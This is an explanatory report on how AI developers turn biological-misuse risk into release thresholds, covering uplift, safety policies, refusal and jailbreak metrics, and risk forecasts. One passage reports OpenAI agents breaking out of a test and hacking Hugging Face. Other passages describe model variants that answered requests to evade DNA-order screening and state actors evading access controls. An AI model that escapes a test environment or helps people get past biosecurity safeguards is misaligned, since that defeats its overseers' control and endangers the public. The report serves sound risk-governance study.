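# Numerical criteria for withholding a frontier AI model over biological misuse

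## What a release decision on biological misuse involves

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell as chat assistants and programming tools. Before releasing one, a developer tests it for biological misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to help make, obtain or spread a harmful pathogen or toxin. The developer also tests whether its safeguards would block requests for such help. It then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

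The tests produce percentages, but the companies' policies mostly concern outcomes that must not happen, and no percentage translates directly into one of those. Nobody can run the decisive experiment either. In a September 2026 Irish Times article, *Artificial intelligence*, Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, said "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Every number in a release decision is therefore a proxy, and much of the argument is about how good a proxy it is.

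### Why a general-purpose model matters to an attacker

The abilities that make a model useful to a drug company could also help an attacker. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments. A developer that removed all these abilities would also take them away from vaccine researchers.

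A chat assistant mostly supplies know-how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, describes the worry as specialised knowledge, troubleshooting and step-by-step instruction that reduce the expertise, resources or time an attacker needs. The technical term is uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet, so a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift over the textbook.

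To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs a laboratory and dangerous materials as well as know-how, and the Forum concedes that information may not be enough to get past those obstacles. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the risk as N × P × H: the number of attempts a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. P is itself a product, because an attempt succeeds only if every necessary stage does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the knowledge right and then a 1% chance of getting through the practical work. The attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A model that raises the knowledge figure to 80% makes success eight times as likely, but the chance is still only 0.8%. Both descriptions are correct, and people who disagree about the danger often have only one of them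 in mind. Anterola and colleagues add that an attacker who can choose among several routes past a physical obstacle has better odds than a single small probability for that obstacle suggests.

How much AI helps attackers in practice is unsettled. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same newspaper article that there was not yet a scientific consensus on the level of risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a virus in order to study it. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that its model Claude was bringing an attack closer. Bettelheim and Owens also cite an Institute for Security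 and Technology poll of over 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The poll measured specialists' concern and did not estimate how likely an attack is.

### The novice and the expert team

Developers worry about two kinds of user. The first is a novice who wants a known agent, one that others have already made and described. "Novice" here usually means someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, and no experience with pathogens. The second is a team of trained biologists with a laboratory who want a new agent that is more dangerous than the known ones.

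A novice with a science degree and an expert team able to engineer a pathogen need different things from a model. The novice needs help understanding methods and working out why an attempt failed. The expert team already has that knowledge and would gain only from ideas or designs that its own members could not produce. A model can therefore score very well on laboratory troubleshooting questions, which are directly relevant to the novice, and still give the expert team little help. There are far more people with science degrees than there are such teams, but a new agent could do far more damage than any known one.

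In May 2025 the Forum found that its members all agreed only on measuring help to low-skilled actors, though several firms also watched for help to skilled ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its models to soon be capable of "novice uplift", while Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that AI had not yet reached the point of creating wholly unknown threats. Anterola and colleagues use a finer scale, which runs from a novice, through a semi-skilled person with a master's degree and an expert team, to a state programme. They find that the companies' lower thresholds correspond to the novice and their upper thresholds, where they exist, to the expert team.

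### Safety policies and system cards

A company records how it makes these decisions in two kinds of document, a frontier safety policy and a system card. The policy sets out, ahead of any particular model, which abilities would worry the company, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy, the earliest from September 2023. These policies began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework. A system card covers one model or family of models. The developer publishes it around the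 time of release to report what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate parts for the biological tests, the threat modelling and the safeguards. Outside evaluators often get early access to a model and may publish their own reports, but the developer still sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and judges the result.

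### From tolerable harm to a decision

A release decision that rests on numbers has seven parts, each leading to the next.

1. **Tolerable harm.** Someone decides how much expected or probable harm would be too much. That level is the risk threshold.
2. **Capability threshold.** Nobody can count the casualties of an unreleased model, so the developer names an ability that would bring the risk near that level, such as meaningful help to a novice seeking a known agent. A model with that ability needs stronger safeguards or stays unreleased.
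3. **Test cutoff.** For each test, the developer picks a score that it will treat as a sign for or against the capability threshold.
4. **Result without safeguards.** Testers switch the protections off, as far as they can, and try hard to get the model's best performance. That effort is called elicitation, and a lazy one makes any model look safe.
5. **Result with safeguards.** Testers switch the protections back on and try to get harmful help anyway. This is red-teaming.
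6. **Residual risk.** The developer estimates the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.
7. **Decision.** The developer compares the residual risk with the harm it said it would tolerate, and releases, restricts or withholds the model.

Few companies work through all of this in order. The Forum notes that a risk threshold measures the danger most directly but is hard to apply reliably, because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, which are easier to measure. The developer may then have no stated level of risk to compare against when it finally has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

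Using test cutoffs to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also takes judgment. The Forum says a single test rarely settles the question. A low score is reassuring only if the test was hard and the testers tried seriously to draw out the model's abilities. Results strong enough to conclude that the model lacks the ability are called rule-out evidence. Without such evidence, a developer may act as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, a product whose model can run commands on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

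Tests with and without safeguards measure different things, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how widely the results can differ. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, received several variants of OpenAI's flagship model before its release in November 2026. Some had their system-level safeguards turned off. These safeguards surround the model and, in this case, were classifiers that detect and block hazardous biology requests. One variant also lacked model-level safeguards, the refusals that a developer trains into the model itself. Others had all safeguards on. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory virology questions, four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

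Refusals varied much more. SecureBio also has a benchmark of requests for help getting past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The variant without any biological safeguards refused none of these requests, and an early variant with only the classifiers off refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout. The model's knowledge hardly changed between variants, so the help a user could get from it depended almost entirely on the safeguards, and for a while on the classifiers alone.

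### Four numbers that go by the name of failure rate

People use "failure rate" for at least four quantities in this field. The examples here are invented.

| What the tester counts | Example | Which direction is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks the model completes | With safeguards off, a model completes 30 of 100 practice tasks: 30% | Up: the model is more capable of harm |
| Attacks that succeed | Red-teamers make 500 attempts and 10 obtain a harmful answer: 2% | Up: determined people get through more often |
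| Harmful requests not refused | A tester sends 1,000 harmful requests and the model answers 40: 4% | Up: the model turns away fewer requests |
| Harmful traffic a classifier misses | Of 10,000 harmful messages, a filter lets 50 pass: 0.5% | Up: the filter has larger gaps |

Part of the confusion comes from using the word "failure" for both models and filters. It is fairly good news if a model fails at 70% of dangerous tasks, but a filter that misses 70% of harmful messages is close to useless.

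The percentages also measure different things. An attack success rate is a share of attempts, and one attempt may involve an afternoon of rewording and many separate messages. A refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that the model or its filters decline, and those requests are often sent only once, with no adversary adapting to the answers. So the 2% in the table does not show a better-protected model than the 4%. A message that a classifier misses may also not lead to a harmful answer, because the model may still refuse it. A model can reach a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing every request, so SecureBio's refusal benchmark, BioTIER, also checks whether the model complies with harmless biology questions.

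Refusals can distort the measure of a model's capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the two have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but differ in what they will answer and who may use them. On a test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. Astra probably scored lower because it refused more questions, not because it knew less. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6 from 78.3%, which is below OpenAI's indicative cutoff of 80% for this test, to 85.0%, which is above it.

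### What a company can hold back

"Not releasing" a model can mean several things, which protect against different dangers. One is pausing training, which makes sense when the model could do harm before any customer uses it, for example through theft or its own actions during tests. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. That incident involved cybersecurity, not biology. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies and conditions for halting deployment in nine.

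A developer that delays a release still plans to release the model later, usually once it has repaired a safeguard. Withholding a model means that no one outside the company gets it while the reason for withholding it still applies, though the company's own staff may keep using it.

A developer can release a model to the public without publishing its weights. Customers then send requests through an API to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor these requests, block some of them and tighten the filters later. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can retrain the model or remove its safety layers, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

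Trusted access, as the companies call it, limits a release to vetted users. An organisation that wants GPT-Rosalind-6 has to show OpenAI a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who logs in. A company can combine this with a delay for everyone else. At the request of the US government, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, before a broader release. A company can also hold back a model on a single subject. Anthropic's leading model in September 2026, Fable, passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considered safer for them, according to The Irish Times.

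Anterola and colleagues represent each form of access by a multiplier on expected harm. Public access through an API has a multiplier of 1, vetted access is below 1, and open weights can be above 1. In a hypothetical case where public access to a model carried an expected harm of 40 units a year and vetted access had a multiplier of 0.1, release only to vetted users would carry an expected harm of 4 units. The researchers assigned the multipliers for cyberattacks by their own judgement, and they thought the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical limit. The multiplier for vetted access depends on how often the wrong people pass the vetting. Anthropic's account of the five cases it disrupted gives reason for concern, because the company concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls".

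## Choosing the level of risk that would stop a release

All the main commitments and laws permit some risk of disaster, although governments and companies usually describe the risk they would not tolerate as "intolerable" or "unacceptable", words that sound as if they rule out any risk. The commitments and laws differ in who chooses the amount of risk to permit and whether anyone has to justify it.

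### What the commitments and laws permit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, but has to explain how it chose them and take advice from its home government "as appropriate". The commitments set no maximum, so a company could choose a one-in-a-million annual chance of an epidemic or one in a hundred. According to the UK government, 27 countries also agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks.

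The European Union's procedure is more detailed but leaves companies much the same freedom. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, may proceed with a model only if its risks are "acceptable". They must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, although a label such as "moderate" counts as an estimate. They also write their own criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin, in case the tests missed an ability or somebody gets around the safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it in advance. This prevents a company from quietly loosening its standard just before a launch,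 but it doesn't prevent the company from choosing a lenient standard at the start.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophic harm but not for its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the routes it lists. The only guide to probability is the word "material", which could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. Large developers choose the thresholds in their published frameworks, but the law requires them to comply with what they publish. A company that included a numerical risk limit would therefore be legally bound by it, so a cautious company lawyer might advise leaving it out.

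Amendments to New York's RAISE Act signed in March 2026 align it closely with the Californian law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk, another law firm, says both laws require large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk". An earlier version of the New York bill had a narrower test, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). That test would exclude an epidemic with a 1% chance of happening, though few people would call such a risk immaterial.

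Companies' own language is similar. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found no developer with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. It quotes Anthropic's 2023 policy, which refers to capability gains that would push risk "past an unacceptable threshold", and Google's 2018 principles, under which the company proceeds despite a material risk only if the benefits "substantially outweigh" it. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company had paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that it thought more capable models required (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This standard for how well a filter works implies that some leakage, and therefore some harm, is tolerable, but it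 doesn't specify how much harm.

These texts all require someone to reduce the risk enough, not to eliminate it, and usually the company decides what counts as enough.

### Why nobody can test for zero

A developer that took "no risk" literally could never release a useful model. Even if the safeguards blocked a million harmful test requests in a row, the next one might get through. More testing lowers the highest failure rate consistent with the results, but never to zero, and it covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model that a developer can't measure by testing it, such as how many people want to start an epidemic and whether a DNA supplier checks its customers.

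A zero limit would also be useless for comparing options. It would rule out both a model with a one-in-ten chance of contributing to a disaster and one with a one-in-a-billion chance, and a safeguard that cut the risk a thousandfold would not change the decision.

People could cause an epidemic before chat assistants existed, so it is more useful to measure how much risk a model adds. Koessler and colleagues call this the marginal risk and recommend stating it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also point out the difficulty of deciding whether the baseline includes models that other companies already sell or will soon sell. If it does, each company can describe its own contribution as small because its competitors are reckless.

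### How other industries turned words into numbers

Decades ago, regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also wanted to prevent certain disasters altogether but had to approve machines that could fail. Koessler and colleagues collect the limits these regulators settled on. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

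British nuclear regulators use two limits. If a plant gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year, the risk is "unacceptable". If the chance is below 1 in a million, it is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that grew out of the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The operator has to keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Critics find ALARP vague, but it gives companies a reason to keep reducing risk after they meet the upper limit, which a single limit would not.

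Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few systematically compared costs and benefits. For accidents that kill individuals, many set the same limit of one in a million a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people at once, the limit ranges from one in a million a year for British regulators of dangerous cargo to one in 100 billion a year for Swiss regulators of tunnels and fixed installations. This 100,000-fold difference suggests that the choice is largely political.

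The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. By the same logic, a limit for biological misuse alone should be stricter than a limit for all the dangers an AI model poses combined. The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a twelve-month window could miss the harm.

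AI developers have almost no record of relevant disasters, whereas aviation has long records of failures. The people AI developers worry about will also adapt to whatever the developers do, which engine parts cannot do.

### A formula for the added harm

A limit on added risk needs an estimate to compare with it. The usual way to build one is to multiply four quantities:

**added annual harm = potential attackers × chance that each tries in a year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success**

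As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100,000 people could attempt an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. That makes 0.1 attempts a year, or one every ten years. If a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%, it adds a 0.2% chance of a successful attack each year. If a successful attack kills 100,000 people, the added harm is 200 expected deaths a year. This is a long-run average of no added deaths in almost every year and 100,000 about once every 500 years.

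The formula closely resembles the N × P × H that Anterola and colleagues use, except that it splits the number of attempts into two parts. It assumes that the model changes only the chance of success, but a model that made an attack look feasible might also lead more people to try.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the best-known estimates. It reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI models passed certain tests. Each answer combines the first three terms of the formula into a single probability. Multiplying the increase in this probability by 100,000 gives a minimum for the added expected deaths,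 since the question covered only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths.

| Scenario | Experts' median chance of an epidemic in 2028 | Rise over the baseline | Added expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 1,200 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 0.95 points | 950 |
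| The influenza scenario, with safeguards on the models and compulsory checks on DNA orders | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 100 |

The 0.4% figure is encouraging, but it depends on AI companies protecting their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a forbidden request, and on the law requiring makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. No single developer can bring this about, because it controls only the protections on its own models.

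All of these numbers are far above the limits used in other industries. The smallest rise in the table, 0.1 percentage points, is a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. Under the British limit for dangerous cargo, any chance above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and the epidemic in the survey would kill at least a hundred times as many. The comparison is rough, because the cargo limit covers one activity in one country while the forecast covers every AI company and the whole world. Still, a developer that adopted an ordinary industrial limit would have to show that its own model accounted for only a small fraction of the 0.1 points. Either the forecasts are much too high, or society is about to accept far more risk from AI than it accepts from transporting dangerous cargo.

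There is some reason to doubt the forecasts. The survey's first scenario had already happened when the institute published its results. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists on the test in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the median expert would then put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute in which the median was again 0.3%. That survey had different respondents and a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Even so, people seem to think a test result matters more when they imagine it than after it has happened.

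### Building the estimate from its parts

When experts give only a single probability, readers can't see how they reached it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) instead estimates six parameters separately for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The parameters are the number of people of a given type, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the police and other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

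The calculation shows why developers worry so much about novices. Righetti assumes that there are about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. AI that could coach people through laboratory work and planning would raise the share of doctorate holders who could make a virus from about 20% to 40%, adding 30,000 people. Among the graduates, the share would rise from about 1% to 11%, adding 2 million. Almost none of these people would ever want to make a virus. Righetti puts the chance that a capable graduate tries in a given year at about 0.03 in a million and assumes that AI would double it, an effect that the four-part formula leaves out.

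Under these assumptions, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, and concludes that AI with these abilities would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's policy.

Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimates were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. That is close agreement by the standards of this field, but at the same value per death, their 6,000 extra deaths come to about $50 billion, half the figure Righetti compares with OpenAI's definition. Two sets of reasonable inputs to one model can therefore put the same AI system on opposite sides of a threshold. The rough agreement between Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute's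 survey is not independent confirmation either, because Righetti co-wrote the survey and used forecasting data in the report.

### The case for an explicit limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should nevertheless write down a risk threshold, mainly because a limit on harm concerns what the public cares about. A capability threshold can cover an ability that is harmless in practice or miss one that is dangerous. A limit on expected deaths avoids this problem, although the estimate compared with it can still be wrong.

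A common unit also makes different dangers comparable. If a company's biology threshold allows 1,000 expected deaths a year and its cyberattack threshold allows ten, the company is probably spending its safety budget badly, but nobody would notice without estimates in the same unit. Koessler and colleagues admit that the estimates would reveal this even without a limit.

Their argument about timing seems stronger. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable. If it has named the acceptable level beforehand, it has to meet that level or publicly change it. A limit on risk also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, which helps in a young field, where any safeguards a regulator prescribed might soon go out of date.

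### Objections, and how good the replies are

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Biological attacks are rare, so there are few past cases from which to calculate how often they normally happen. Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and they disagree widely. In the survey that Parry and colleagues describe, the middle half of the risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1% a year. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that range means 5 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The same people's median forecast for a laboratory trial was that 27% of the novices with access to AI models would complete three core tasks, but 5.2% did. The virologists, who know the subject best, made the least accurate forecasts.

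Defenders of risk thresholds reply that a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it has calculated one, and that even a bad written estimate gives critics something to correct. Evidence can also improve the estimates. After the forecasters learned the result of the trial, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and their answers moved much closer together, though some of that convergence may have come from seeing one another's forecasts.

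A related complaint is that a figure such as "a rise of 1.2 percentage points" looks like a measurement when it is the median of some educated guesses. Righetti's estimate of 1.0% has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, so a company with a limit of 2% could call the model safe or unsafe depending on which part of the range it used. Righetti also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions with similar methods. The obvious remedy is to publish the range and decide in advance which part of it must fall below the limit. The EU Code's safety margin is a step in this direction, but the company chooses the size of the margin. A company that required the top of Righetti's range to fall below its limit would be using a figure thirteen times the central estimate, and might never release anything.

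Another problem with averages is that a few very bad outcomes can dominate them. Righetti's range for the deaths in one epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If 19 epidemics out of 20 kill 100,000 people and the twentieth kills 10 million, the average is 595,000 deaths, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the one rare case. A slightly higher or lower estimate of that case's probability would change the average substantially. The survey's minimum of 1,200 deaths could be far too low for the same reason. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same rise of 1.2 points means 30,000 expected deaths a year.

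Many regulators in other industries set separate limits for accidents of different sizes and plot them on a chart of frequency against number of deaths. A developer could do the same, with one limit for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people and a much lower one for those that kill more than 10 million. It would then withhold a model that made the largest epidemics too likely, even if the average number of deaths expected were acceptable. But there is least evidence about the largest epidemics, so the estimate used to apply the stricter limit would be less reliable.

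A limit on expected deaths also leaves out the people a model might save by speeding up vaccine research. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for a more beneficial activity, and they describe a similar approach by maritime regulators, who used aviation to estimate how much benefit society seems to require for each expected death and applied that ratio to ships. The regulators measured benefit by company revenue, but an AI company's revenue would be a poor measure of the value of a medical discovery. Nobody seems to have a better measure yet, so any allowance for benefits would be about as uncertain as the estimate of harm.

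Some people object more broadly that general-purpose AI is like electricity, and that electricity suppliers aren't responsible for everything their customers do. Koessler and colleagues think this is a reason to specify which harms a limit covers. They think the case for a limit is strongest when a single event could do enormous damage and no company between the developer and the user could be held responsible. An epidemic started by a customer of a chat assistant fits that description well.

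Finally, a limit that decides releases gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. The estimates are so uncertain that it could do this without lying, by choosing the more optimistic of two defensible assumptions at each step. As a safeguard, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different outside assessor and combining the answers, so that no single assessor controls the total. A regulator could also check the estimates or make its own, but this would take expertise and, for some inputs, intelligence on terrorist groups that no company has.

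### Letting risk estimates set the capability thresholds

Because of these objections, Koessler and colleagues don't recommend letting a risk estimate decide a release. They propose that a company first choose a risk threshold, then use it to set a capability threshold. The company would mainly compare each new model's test results with the capability threshold. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

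Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, and the answers show how a company might work backwards from an acceptable risk to a capability threshold. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, against 5% with only the internet, the median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% a year. If half succeeded, the forecast was 1.3%. A company willing to add at most 0.5 points to the baseline would therefore set its threshold somewhere between 25% and 50% success in that trial. Five times as many successful novices only about doubled the estimated risk, presumably because laboratory skill is just one of the things an attacker needs.

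Working backwards from an acceptable level of risk could make a threshold looser as well as stricter. Koessler and colleagues think companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and neglect how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

This arrangement leaves the forecast as uncertain as before, and any error in it becomes an error in the capability threshold, where it is harder to see. The threshold can also go out of date without any change in the model. The same ability would carry less risk if governments made DNA screening compulsory, and more if a terrorist group began recruiting biologists. But the arrangement is still better than judging the risk in the last weeks before a launch, because the company makes its guesses before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders have time to dispute the result.

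Koessler and colleagues would still let the risk estimate influence a release directly, as a warning. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, even though the model had stayed below its capability thresholds. They would give the estimates more weight if forecasting methods improved. They also think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under both the EU Code and the Californian law, however, companies set their own thresholds.

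## Writing capability thresholds with numbers in them

Once a company has decided how much harm it will tolerate, it still has to define what a model must be able to do to cause that much harm. AI companies have mostly defined this in words, such as being able to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Percentages come in later, when testers have to judge whether a model with a particular score meets that description.

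Companies could have based their thresholds on something other than capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum also describes compute thresholds, which specify the processing power a developer uses to train a model, and outcome-based thresholds, which describe how a malicious user would bring about an unacceptable result. The Forum considers capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute. Compute is easy to count, and a company knows the figure before it starts training, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do in biology, since a model trained without any virology papers may have taken as much computing power as one trained on all of them.

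### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has used its current levels, High and Critical, since April 2025. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways", according to the news article *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

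The other four companies revised their documents in 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the second version of Meta's framework both date from April. xAI (2026) issued a new framework on 30 June, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic has one threshold for known biological and chemical weapons and another for new ones, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2 outside the policy.

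| Threshold | Actor helped | Harm | Number in the wording | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Severe harm by existing routes | None for how many novices | No deployment until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert team | Severe harm by new routes | None | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Catastrophic damage from a known type of weapon | None | Classifiers, red-teaming and security at least as strong as today's |
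| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 or worse, from a new weapon | "Hundreds" of such specialists; "millions of dollars" | Protections at least as strong as for CB-1, covering more uses |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Written safety argument and internal review before outside release |
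| Meta, high risk | Actors in Meta's threat scenarios | A catastrophic outcome | None | Tests with and without safeguards; release only if the model meets Meta's standards |
| xAI, June 2026 | Malicious actors | Serious injury to people, property or national security | None; under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered in the previous version | Release only if xAI judges the risk acceptable |

Google's abbreviation CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The "expert team" in OpenAI's Critical row follows the classification by Anterola and colleagues.

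The few numbers in the current wording are in footnotes to CB-2, and they describe the people a tester should imagine. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent doctorate holders from top programmes. Without AI, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place all the way from design to deployment. None of these numbers is a score the model has to reach on a test.

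OpenAI's High threshold has a similar gap. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. For a group that size, a company could read the threshold as meaning 2,000 people or all 20 million, a ten-thousandfold difference. Anthropic's "significantly help", Google's "uplift" and Meta's "substantially contribute" are just as imprecise.

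The companies think biological ability can be measured. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists measurability as one of five criteria for the risks the company tracks. But tests go out of date faster than policies do, which makes numerical thresholds hard to keep current. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A verbal threshold stays usable when the tests change, though it also leaves the company free to decide what the new results mean.

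Crossing the CB-2 threshold also doesn't automatically stop Anthropic from releasing a model. For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-2, it thinks developers should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats, though it may well do more.

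How a threshold applies also depends on what a company does when the evidence is unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI treated an unreleased model as a possible Critical risk in cybersecurity because it could not rule the ability out. Meta similarly could not rule out that its Muse Wonder model reached the high-risk threshold in biology and chemistry without safeguards, and it rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*).

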